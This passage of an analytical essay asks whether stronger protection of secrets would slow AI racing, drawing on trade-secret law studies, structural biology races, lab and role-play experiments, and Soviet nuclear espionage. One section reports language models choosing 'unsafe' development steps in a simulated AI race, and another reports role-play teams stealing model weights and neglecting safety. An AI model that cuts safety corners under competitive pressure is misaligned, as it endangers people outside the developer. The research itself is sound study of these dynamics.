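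A firm's sales can grow faster because it develops products faster or because competitors can no longer copy its existing products, so faster sales growth is not the same as racing. Nguyen and colleagues' best evidence on development comes from press releases about new products. They counted a launch as highly successful if the rise in the firm's share price in the days around the announcement was in the top quarter for all announcements that year. Over the three years after adoption, firms had between 0.35 and 0.52 more such launches than they would otherwise have had, though there was no clear change in the first year.

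They conclude that protected firms develop more products. But their measure depends on how investors react, and investors should value a product more if rivals cannot copy it. A firm could therefore score higher after its state adopted the doctrine, even if it launched the same products on the same dates. The measure also leaves out development time and whether the firm tested the product properly.

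Research spending would be a more direct sign of racing, but the evidence on it conflicts. Klasa and colleagues found no change in research spending, capital investment, acquisitions or advertising, even though sales growth rose by about two points relative to competitors in other states. That makes it more likely that the firms were keeping customers whom imitators would otherwise have taken. But Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Qiu and Wang, which found that the doctrine encouraged firms to invest more in knowledge.

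The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979 that 47 states had adopted by 2013, also seems to have increased research. It covers theft and breaches of confidence, so it fits what the security claim means by theft better than the doctrine does. According to Contigiani and colleagues, Png found in 2017 that larger firms in technology-intensive fields spent more on research in states that had enacted it. The opposing claim predicts this, although firms can influence a statute more easily than a court ruling.

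### Inventors with fewer places to go produced less

Contigiani and colleagues found that the doctrine reduced innovation. They followed 353,889 American inventors from 1976 to 2003 and counted each one's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Inventors in states that adopted the doctrine produced 4% to 6% less by this measure over the next two to four years. The estimate after five years is similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because only half as many of the affected inventors remain in the data by then.

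In a narrower comparison based on the PepsiCo case, Contigiani and colleagues found that Illinois inventors produced about 7% less after 1995 than inventors in seven Midwestern states they counted as not having the doctrine. Rulings against the doctrine had no measurable effect, which makes sense because they usually left the law unchanged.

A fall in patents could mean that firms had relaxed their pace, as the security claim predicts. Contigiani and colleagues considered other explanations, the simplest being that secrecy now worked better. A patent requires the firm to publish its invention, so a firm that can rely on secrecy may prefer not to apply. Patents would then fall even if firms were inventing as fast as before, or faster.

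To test whether firms were only replacing patents with secrets, Contigiani and colleagues separated products with few components, such as chemicals, from products with many, such as computers. A company whose product depends on a single patent has a lot to lose by giving it up, while a company with dozens of patents on one product can keep some inventions secret and still have legal protection. If firms were only switching to secrecy, citations per patent should have fallen mainly for the complex products. Instead, citations fell by about 5% for the simpler products and hardly changed for the complex ones. The researchers conclude that a switch to secrecy explains part of the fall but not all of it.

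They also asked whether inventors had fewer new ideas because fewer people were moving between firms and bringing knowledge with them. If so, patents should have combined technologies in less unusual ways, but they did not.

Contigiani and colleagues favour an explanation based on inventors' career incentives. Good patents show other employers how able an inventor is, which leads to job offers or a better deal from the present employer. The doctrine makes offers from direct competitors less valuable, because a court may block the move. Inventors then have less reason to excel in their own field and more reason to produce work that is useful in fields where the doctrine does not apply. Patents on the simpler products later influenced a wider range of technologies, as one would expect from this explanation. Contigiani and colleagues say they cannot test it precisely, but it fits better than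 the alternatives.

If this explanation is right, innovation slowed because staff had weaker incentives, not because firms felt safe enough to be careful. An AI company that kept its secrets by making it hard for researchers to leave might slow its own innovation in the same way.

The results for firms and inventors can therefore both be true of the same company. It may file fewer patents because it keeps more secrets, get less from inventors who cannot easily leave, and still sell more because nobody copies its products. Neither patents nor sales measure how quickly the company develops those products.

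Together, Png's result and the fall in patents resemble what the spillover model predicts, which is that better protection makes firms do more research but can leave them with less progress. The resemblance may be accidental. In the model, progress suffers because less knowledge passes between firms, and Contigiani and colleagues found no support for a similar explanation. The two results also come from different laws.

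### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Researchers disagree on which states had the doctrine. Contigiani and colleagues took their list from an earlier study, while Klasa and colleagues compiled their own from legal surveys and court rulings.

| State | Contigiani and colleagues | Klasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Adopted in 2006 | Adopted in the 1960s |
| Florida | Rejected in 2001 | Adopted in the 1960s, rejected in 2001 |
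| Massachusetts | Rejected in 1995 | Adopted in 1994 |
| New York | Adopted in 1997, reversed in 2003 | Adopted in 1919 |
| North Carolina | Rejected in 1976 | Adopted in 1976 |
| Pennsylvania | Adopted in 2010 | Adopted in 1982 |

Some of these gaps are large. Contigiani and colleagues' data end in 2003, so they treat Pennsylvania as a state without the doctrine throughout, while Klasa and colleagues treat it as having the doctrine for most of their period. Such mistakes usually make an effect look smaller than it is, but they could also help explain why the studies disagree. Nguyen and colleagues use a third list, with 34 rulings, and get similar results when they use Klasa and colleagues' list instead. The result for inventors holds when California is left out and in the comparison between Illinois and other Midwestern states. But that comparison treats Michigan as a state without the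 doctrine, although Klasa and colleagues found that Michigan's courts adopted it in the 1960s and did not reject it until 2002.

The comparison firms may also react to the change. Shi and Jiang, in *Do rivals' trade secret protections affect a firm's trade credit?*, studied firms that lacked such protection but whose rivals gained it. These firms reduced their trade credit, meaning deferred payment between businesses and their suppliers. Shi and Jiang attribute this to weaker bargaining power and lower demand for capital.

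Nguyen and colleagues' growth figures come from comparing firms in the same broad industry in the same year, so many of the comparison firms compete with the protected ones. If protected firms gain one point of growth and cause their competitors to lose one point, the estimated effect is two points even though the industry as a whole is growing no faster. The figures can therefore show that protected firms grew faster than their competitors, but not that the whole industry grew faster, and for AI the overall pace may matter more than which company leads.

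Shi and Jiang's result is also weak evidence about followers. If the opposing claim is right, followers should spend more on their own research, but a lower demand for capital suggests that some firms cut back instead. However, trade credit is a very indirect measure of research spending, and many of the firms were probably not trying to catch a leader.

Estimates can also be wrong when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows. Suppose the doctrine adds one point to growth in its first year, two in its second and three in its third. State A adopts it in 2001 and State B in 2003. Between 2002 and 2003, growth rises by one point in B because of its new law, and by one point in A because the effect of its older law is still growing. Comparing B with A would therefore show no effect, although the law helped firms in both states. The standard regression includes some comparisons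 like this, and in bad cases they can reverse the sign of the result.

The danger is smaller when many firms never come under the law, because comparisons with those firms avoid the problem. About half of the firms in Nguyen and colleagues' sample never did, and only about 6% of the yearly observations in Contigiani and colleagues' data come from places with the doctrine in force. Nguyen and colleagues' estimates also do not keep growing, at 2.5 points in the year of adoption, 3.0 in the next year and 2.2 after that. This is reassuring, but the yearly estimates come from the same kind of regression and could have the same faults.

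### Spare capacity and precautions

Klasa and colleagues' main results concern whether safer secrets give a firm financial slack. They reasoned that a firm worried about its secrets should avoid borrowing too much. If a rival obtained the secrets, the firm would need money quickly to defend its position, and a firm already deep in debt would struggle to raise it. Unused borrowing capacity is therefore a reserve against theft, and a firm that feels safer should need less of it.

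The data fit this account. After a state adopted the doctrine, firms there increased their debt by about 1.3 cents for every dollar of assets, which is 5.6% of the average level. In the three states that later dropped the doctrine, debt fell by a similar amount. The increase appeared only in more competitive industries and only among firms whose local industry employed many managers or graduates, the people most likely to know secrets. Banks also cut the margin they charged above a benchmark interest rate by 5.7%.

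Firms and banks were responding to the risk of theft, before any particular theft had happened. This is some of the best evidence that fear of theft affects what companies do, which both claims depend on in some form. It also weakens the suggestion that companies ignore theft when making large decisions, at least in the industries where the effect appeared.

When the law protected their secrets better, firms borrowed more and bought back more of their own shares, which passed money to shareholders. Their research and investment did not change, so they do not seem to have used the slack to race. But their borrowing and buybacks are less encouraging for the security claim, because a firm that has borrowed more and returned the money to its owners has less left to pay for a long delay. If AI companies behaved like this, better security would reduce the pressure on them but also leave them less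 able to afford to slow down.

Keeping debt low protects a company from its competitors, but it does not make the company's products safer. The other outcomes in these studies do not measure safety precautions either. Contigiani and colleagues counted patents; Nguyen and colleagues measured sales, launches and share issues; and Klasa and colleagues looked at job moves, borrowing and investment. A firm could have doubled its safety testing or abandoned it without changing these figures much. Product recalls, workplace injuries and pollution would be better measures, and researchers could compare them across states before and after the same court rulings.

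## Whether fear of being beaten lowers quality: evidence from structural biology

Research on structural biologists makes it possible to test the second half of the security claim, that fear of losing a lead makes competitors take less care. These scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each structure first. A public archive records how long each team took and how well it did the work. The trade-secret studies could not test this part of the claim because they did not measure care.

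### When to stop improving and publish

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who has started a project and must decide how long to work on it. Extra time makes the work better, though by less and less, but it also gives a rival more chance to publish first. A scientist who works for m months expects a reward of

e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [πH + (1 − π)L]

P is the project's potential, the credit that perfect work on it would bring. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises towards 1 with time, m. π is the chance of finishing first, which falls as m rises. H and L are the shares of credit that go to the first and second teams, and r measures how much the scientist prefers credit now to credit later.

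The scientist cannot see what rivals are doing. She thinks there is a probability g that someone else is on the same project, and that this person started at most D months before or after her. If both work for the same time, it follows that the best moment to stop is when

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(H − L) / (2D[H − g(H − L)/2])

The left side is the proportional gain in quality from a little more time. The last term is the pressure from a possible rival, which is zero if there is no rival. It grows when a rival is more likely, when second place earns less, or when rivals tend to start close together. More pressure leads researchers to stop earlier and produce worse work.

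P does not appear in this condition, so a scientist without rivals would take as much care over an important protein as over an obscure one. But important projects attract more scientists, which raises g. Hill and Stein therefore predict that the most promising projects will be the most rushed and the lowest in quality.

### A field that dates and grades its work

The Protein Data Bank is a worldwide archive of protein structures. Most of its contributors grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. The archive lists when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. Hill and Stein measure time spent as the gap between these two dates. This leaves out growing the crystals, which can take longest, so they interpret their results on speed more cautiously than those on quality.

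The quality index combines three scores. Resolution measures how fine the detail in the X-ray data is. R-free measures how well the model fits the tenth of the data that the scientist set aside. The third score counts the parts of the protein that bend at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists cannot inflate them.

Hill and Stein also estimated how promising each project looked before it began. They did this by predicting each paper's citation ranking from facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene that codes for it and the number of earlier papers about it. They didn't use actual citations because those may partly reflect how well a team did the work. A statistical procedure picked the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The predictions account for only about 18% of the variation in rankings,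 which is enough to compare large groups of projects but not to judge a single project reliably.

### Promising projects were faster and worse

The main comparison covers 16,215 structures, each the first for its protein. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted potential with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a close race than the less promising ones, whose chance was about 6%. Teams finished the more promising projects about two and a half months sooner than the others, which took about 1.8 years. The resulting structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the scores followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would take a structure from the middle to about the bottom quarter.

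When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap in quality was still about half a standard deviation, so it probably doesn't arise just because careless scientists prefer famous proteins. The estimated difference in time became too imprecise to support a conclusion.

A more serious possibility is that important proteins are harder to solve. Controlling for protein size, a good guide to difficulty, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10%. To account for difficulty that size does not capture, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, consortia that aim to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible. Their scientists depend less on being first, and only 19% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with 83% of other scientists'. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too.

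Scientists in the consortia and those who competed for publication did work of similar quality on unpromising proteins. Quality fell for both groups as a protein's potential rose, but it fell about 0.4 standard deviations further among the competing scientists. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition. The consortia also spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while the competing scientists spent less time on them.

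The 0.4 estimate could be too low because the consortia may feel some competition themselves. It could also be too high if the consortia differ in another way that matters more for important proteins, such as having larger teams.

Structures that ended in a race took about five months less than others but were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the rivals they expect, and that in most of the races they could identify, the participants did not know they were racing until the end. They therefore also compared human proteins with those of other organisms, because human proteins attract more competition. They estimate that the extra competition shortened projects by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that structures of human proteins differ in quality from the others only because of competition, which nobody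 can fully check, though the human proteins were slightly less complex.

Hill and Stein then changed scientists' beliefs directly, in a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Half read that there was less than a 10% chance of another team working on something very similar, and half that the chance was above 90%. Those told the chance was low said they would take 17 months to finish, and those told it was high said 11. The high-chance group also planned fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, but their score for care was only 3.4% lower. Fear of a rival therefore affected planned speed much more than planned care, though part of that difference may arise because scientists might be more willing to admit to hurrying than to skipping checks.

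The pattern was similar in a larger survey that drew 8,237 responses across several sciences. In every field, scientists who expected a rival were planning to finish sooner, and in nearly every field they were also planning fewer checks. However, fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied.

### Scientists overestimate what losing costs

How much a scientist should hurry depends on what second place is worth. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured the value of second place using 1,611 races from the same archive. In each race, at least two teams deposited the same or a very similar structure before any of the deposits became public. The teams could not see each other's deposits, and luck seems to have largely decided who won, although scientists from top universities won slightly more often.

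The losing paper was 2.6 percentage points less likely to appear in a journal, from a base of 88%, and about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. It received 21% fewer citations, which still left it with 44% of the pair's total. Over the next five years, the later work of scientists on losing teams drew 20% fewer citations, or 34% fewer if the scientists were early in their careers.

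In a survey of 822 structural biologists, Hill and Stein found that scientists expect being beaten to harm them much more than it does in real races. The survey described a strong project and a rival who publishes in *Science*, so the fairest comparison is with races in which one team published in a top journal and the loser learned early that it had lost.

| | What scientists expected | All races or projects | Closest comparison |
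|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost, relative to the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The first row may exaggerate the error, because scientists may count rivals whose work overlaps with theirs in ways the archive does not show. But the mistake about citations could matter a lot on its own. Under the stopping condition above, a scientist who expects to lose 59% of the credit by coming second feels about three times as much pressure as one who expects to lose 21%.

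This matters because the security claim concerns confidence. If AI companies overestimate their rivals as badly as these scientists do, accurate information about the competition might calm them more than better security would. A company could also improve its security and remain just as afraid. However, neither study linked individual scientists' fears to the quality of their structures.

Some teams learned they had lost before finishing their own structure. Those that carried on took about 1.4 years longer to go from X-ray data to publication than teams that learned only after depositing their structure. They included more proteins in their papers and wrote more about what the proteins do. They were also more likely to use a technique that builds on a similar known structure, which suggests they learned from the winner. A follower that loses a race may therefore slow down and do broader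 work, though this comparison leaves out teams that gave up.

### What the parallel with AI can support

Hill and Stein name three conditions for the pattern to appear in another field. Competitors must agree on which projects are promising, they must lose something by finishing second, and more time must produce better work. AI companies seem to meet the first two. The third fits precautions such as longer testing, but fits less well if making a system safe requires a breakthrough that may come early or never.

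Quality and safety also differ in who suffers from neglect. A scientist who publishes a poor structure loses some of the credit herself, but much of the harm from an unsafe AI system could fall on people outside the company that built it. A company might therefore take too little care even if it had no rivals, and removing its fear of being beaten would not fix that.

Poor structures can also be redone, whereas a disaster caused by an AI system might not be repairable. Later teams have recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, usually by running a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. At $120,000 per structure, their range is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. In an earlier draft of *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2024) assumed $100,000 per structure and estimated $1.9 billion to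 $5.5 billion. Both ranges imply roughly 19,000 to 55,000 structures' worth of extra work, so the amount of repetition to blame on racing is more uncertain than its price.

AI companies can also speed up by spending more instead of checking less, whereas structural biologists put only slightly more people on their most promising projects.

### Would better protection have slowed these scientists?

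Both studies measure fear of preemption, not fear of theft. In the races, each team had completed the work before the winner's structure became public, and the questions in the survey experiment were about another team working on a similar project. Neither study included a question about whether scientists feared theft.

Structural biologists guard their results because a structure is expensive to produce and easy to imitate. In the survey, 80% said they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. The archive keeps a deposited structure hidden until publication, and the journal's editors and reviewers see only a receipt. Yet the scientists put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%. Stronger protection at that stage could have done little to reassure them. In the earlier worked example, a rival's independent progress similarly removed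 most of the benefit of security.

Protection might help more early in a project, when a leak could bring in a rival who would otherwise work on something else. Stopping the leak would lower g and give the first team more time. An honour system once gave crystallographers this kind of protection by discouraging them from taking on each other's current projects. Hill and Stein report that it broke down as the field grew and became more competitive. It also depended on scientists knowing what their colleagues were working on, which secrecy makes harder.

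The model also fits the opposing argument that security widens the gap between winning and losing. A wider gap between H and L gives both teams more reason to hurry, and a bigger prize attracts more competitors. In 2018 the journal *PLoS Biology* tried to narrow the gap by announcing that it would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, so a team that comes second can still publish there. Hill and Stein do not test whether the policy made anyone more careful.

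## Laboratory experiments and simulation exercises

Hill and Stein could compare scientists who faced more or less competition, but they could not choose which scientists to protect from theft. Researchers can do this in a laboratory experiment because they write the rules. But the players are usually strangers competing for small sums, who have no company to run and whose choices can't harm anyone.

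### Protection in a treasure hunt

Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025), in *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, had groups of four people search a board of hexagons for hidden treasure. The treasures lay in clusters of three. The first find in a cluster represented a breakthrough and was worth 320 points, while the other two represented follow-up discoveries and were worth 80 each. Only 5% of the hexagons held treasure, but next to a known treasure the chance was at least a third. Each round, players learned how many points a search would cost them, from 5 to 35, and chose whether to search or skip.

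Fifteen groups played with protection, which gave whoever found a first treasure the sole right to search around it. Another fifteen groups played without it, so anyone could search around anyone else's find. Thirty-four people played alone. Each group played four games of 50 rounds.

Players who knew the odds and calculated perfectly would search for first treasures about 20% more often under protection, because finding one would then also secure its follow-ups. The opposing claim relies on the same reasoning. The real players searched for first treasures 60% of the time with protection and 53% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

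Lampert and colleagues think this is because people who learn the odds by experience care more about how often a search succeeds than about how much a success is worth. Protection made breakthroughs more valuable but not more frequent. Consistent with this explanation, people who played alone searched about as often when a first treasure was worth 260 points as when it was worth 320. A company that calculates the value of a lead before investing might respond more strongly to protection.

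Protection had a clearer effect after a first treasure had been found. Players then searched 90% of the time without protection and 78% with it. (Lampert and colleagues give the second figure as 72% elsewhere in the paper.) The gap was widest when searching was expensive, because a player without protection had to dig at once or risk losing the treasure, while a protected player could wait for a cheaper round.

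This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the security claim, since players with a safe lead took their time. But they waited to save money, and the game had no precautions to spend the time on. The protection was also stronger than security can be, because it kept rivals away from the follow-up treasures altogether. That removed the fear of preemption as well as the fear of theft.

Players searched more overall without protection, but they needed 8.4 searches per treasure, compared with about 7 under protection, partly because several players would dig for the same one. As in the spillover model, more effort did not mean proportionally more progress.

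Earlier experiments on protection gave mixed results, according to Lampert and colleagues' summary. Torrance and Tomlinson, using a simulation of research and development, and Brüggemann and colleagues, using a word game similar to Scrabble, found that protection led to fewer and worse innovations. Buchanan and Wilson, and Dimmig and Erlei, found little or no effect. Many of these tasks were complicated, which makes the results hard to explain. In Torrance and Tomlinson's simulation, for example, patent costs or licence fees could have caused the worse results.

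*Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model* (Isaac and Reynolds, 1988) tested in the laboratory how research spending depends on appropriability, meaning how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep. Its abstract reports that players spent less when they could keep more. This contradicts both the opposing claim and the spillover model, in which leaks discourage research, but one sentence in an abstract is weak evidence against a standard result. A later experiment by Isaac and Reynolds, *Schumpeterian competition in experimental markets*, found that four competing sellers together did more research than a monopolist, which is a result about the number of rivals rather than protection.

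### A race with safe and unsafe steps

None of these games let players choose to be careless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built a game around that choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 completed the experiment. The nearest precedent they cite is Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), an experiment on a repeated patent race.

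In each round, both players choose a safe or an unsafe step at the same time. A safe step moves a player's company forward by 1.0 and an unsafe step by 1.5. If both play safe, each earns 1 point for the round, and if both play unsafe, each earns 2. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points (worth £2), and players who tie split the prize.

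Only the winner can then suffer a setback, which wipes out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Fernández Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who played unsafe in half of the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

These rules give players a strong incentive to take a small risk. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60%. Two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them takes a single unsafe step, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points, with a 6.7% chance of losing them. The expected payoff is then about 103 points, or about 99 if the maximum risk is 90%.

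Players chose the unsafe step 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that each person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

The higher figure at 10% is also less reliable than it looks. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing how the first players behaved, and the groups differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

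The rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that the player would too were roughly twice as high. This is a correlation, because each move depends on everything that happened before it, but it appeared in every version of the analysis that included the rival's move.

The finding in the title, that falling behind makes people less careful, has weaker support. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance. In their fullest models, the effect appears only when both players had just played safe. It is barely statistically significant in one of these models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In a simpler model, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. Position is hard to interpret in this game because players get ahead by taking unsafe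 steps.

The claim that better security reduces racing depends on leaders being more careful when their lead is safe. This experiment gives only slight evidence that leaders are more careful at all, and it does not test whether a safe lead makes them more so, because players cannot steal steps from each other. Its stronger result is that players, who could see their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, seem to have responded to carelessness with carelessness. If a company's security also hid how careful it was being, its rivals could not match its care, but they could not react to its shortcuts either.

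### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same two-player game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026). The table compares how often people and models played unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
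| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied much more from one another than most of the models varied from game to game. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

The models also responded to different things. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5. The best predictor was the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano and the maximum risk of a setback for two of the Gemini models.

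In versions with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 33% of its moves when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, the pattern described in the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper. But a sentence in the prompt giving the company's executive a high appetite for risk had a larger effect than position in the race, and it reversed the pattern. GPT-5-nano then played unsafe in 50% of its moves when last and 63% when leading.

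The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven in the table, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers put the same rules in a different story. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company executives when testing the security claim.

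### No experiment combines theft with precautions

None of the experiments described here varies theft and precautions together. Players in the treasure hunt can lose the benefit of a discovery to a rival but have no option to be careful, while the AI race game offers that option but has no theft. The experiments therefore test separate parts of the argument, and combining their results would require assuming that people who slow down to save money would also slow down to be safe.

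Better security could make leaders more careful, but it could also intensify the contest for the lead. Only an experiment with two stages could show which effect is larger. Players would first compete for a lead, and the winner would then decide how carefully to use it while a rival might steal from them.

The experiments also do not cover cases where players' fear of theft could be mistaken. In the treasure hunt, the board marked the protected area, so players knew whether they had protection.

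### Theft in role-play exercises

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise about the development of advanced AI, includes both theft and precautions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the exercise's three main facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

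The players form four teams. Two represent governments, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team may take two actions of any kind, such as signing a treaty or bribing a rival's employee, and decides which AI research to pursue. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit to their decisions before the facilitator reveals what happens. Each team also has scores for its military, diplomatic and cyber power, which help determine whether its actions succeed, often along with a dice roll.

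Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Governments stole more often than companies did. Late in a game, one bloc often had the best AI research while the other had more cyber power, and the bloc with more cyber power would try to steal from the other. Companies and governments sometimes pooled their cyber power to defend themselves, but the attacks could still succeed.

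Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe several reactions to a theft in the final turn. Sometimes the two blocs launched cyber or military attacks on each other, and sometimes they negotiated. In other games nobody responded, and both blocs deployed their most advanced AI. According to the security claim, a robbed company will speed up or take fewer precautions, but a team robbed in the final turn has little time to do either.

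The facilitators write that players were often "blindsided" by theft late in the game because they had failed to secure their systems. Fear of theft is therefore unlikely to have driven those teams' earlier decisions. Companies still commonly neglected safety until near the end of the game, which suggests that the ordinary race was enough to cause this neglect.

When all research was public, companies in the games almost always raced to advance as fast as possible. This fits poorly with the idea in *Hot Take* that nobody would race for something anyone could copy, although a company could still gain by moving first. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Some teams paused development earlier, and the facilitators thought those games often went better. But if players rarely wait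 when they are about to finish, a more secure lead may not persuade them to wait.

### Why the games cannot show cause

The facilitators did not randomly assign teams to good or poor security, so teams that feared theft cannot be fairly compared with teams that did not. Thefts seem to have mattered most late in the game, when the race was already close and the players knew the end was near. Conflict after a theft may therefore have come from the theft, the close race or the approaching end, and the facilitators' impressions are not enough to tell which.

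The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour. The designers made cyber power one of the few resources that every team has and allowed secret actions, so it is not surprising that players used them to steal. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. Facilitators who had helped to design the game judged the results of many actions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could push the story in particular directions.

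The records are also incomplete, because facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and some of the later analysis relied on memory. The facilitators exchanged lessons while the games were going on, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be. Frequent theft in the games shows that informed players consider stealing an obvious move under these rules, but not how often real companies steal from each other.

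The dice rolls partly make up for the lack of random assignment. When two attacks have the same chance of success and only one succeeds, the roll alone determines which victim loses its secrets. With a record of every attempt, researchers could compare how carefully the two victims behaved afterwards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and it would measure the effect of suffering a theft, which may differ from the effect of fearing one.

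## Espionage in the early nuclear weapons race

Soviet spies took American and British research on the atomic bomb throughout the 1940s, in the best-documented theft of technical information during any race. Unlike AI companies, the states in this race did not have to please customers or investors, were at war for much of the period, and could imprison or execute spies. The case can therefore show whether fear of theft has ever changed the pace of a race, but it is weak evidence of how often companies would react the same way.

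### What the spies took and how much time it saved

Guive Assadi's *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws lessons for AI from the work of several historians. The most valuable secret the spies obtained was the design of the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, each passed it to the Soviet Union without knowing about the other. Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee in the British team, and Ted Hall was an American who volunteered to spy at 19. Other spies supplied plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, data on a Canadian reactor and a tiny sample of uranium-235, the isotope used in the Hiroshima bomb. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the staff of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, but they delivered about 10,000 pages. Most of them spied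 because they believed in communism.

The plutonium design was especially useful because the Western Allies controlled the world's best uranium ore. The Soviet Union could make plutonium from its poorer ore, but extracting enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb would have been slow and expensive. Receiving the design from two sources also reassured Soviet leaders that it was not American disinformation.

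The Soviet program also got help from public information. Days after Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that gave Soviet engineers a list of problems to solve. Protection against spies could not have kept that information from them.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American one, in August 1949. The historian David Holloway, whom Assadi quotes, thinks it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies that spying saved two to three years. Other estimates are lower. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Energy Department, estimates that spying saved 12 to 18 months or more. In November 1950 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, said Fuchs had saved the Soviets between one and two years, according to the newspaper report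 *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past).

Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything they received. He accepts, however, that it "surely saved much uncertainty". Assadi replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so he finds a saving of two to three years plausible, though he regards Holloway's figure as a subjective guess.

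The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. If Holloway is right, perfect security against spies would have extended it to six or seven, a large gain for a leading country that wanted time to be careful. If Gordin is right, perfect security might not have extended the monopoly at all, but it would have left both sides less certain when it would end. Assadi thinks the certainty itself mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but supported one in 1950, partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

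### Fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project began because scientists and politicians feared that Germany would build the bomb first, not that it would steal American work. This fear was mistaken, and an essay in the New York Review of Books describes Roosevelt's decision to give the bomb top priority as "spurred by false fear" of what Hitler was doing. Germany had a research programme but decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale one. Better protection of American secrets could not have calmed the Americans, who thought German physicists could succeed without stealing those secrets, but better knowledge of German progress might have.

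Even the news that Germany had no bomb programme to deter did not slow the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned this in late 1944 and left Los Alamos, but no other scientist resigned for this reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July. The war with Japan was still going on, so we cannot tell whether the project continued because of that war or because so many people were already committed to finishing it.

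The Americans also feared that Germany would learn what they were doing. According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), this fear was the main reason for much of the project's secrecy. The secrecy hid both progress and methods, and it worked against Germany, whose physicists heard only rumours. But it also alerted the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that British and American scientists were suddenly publishing much less about nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to warn him. Soviet intelligence had already heard about the British work in 1941.

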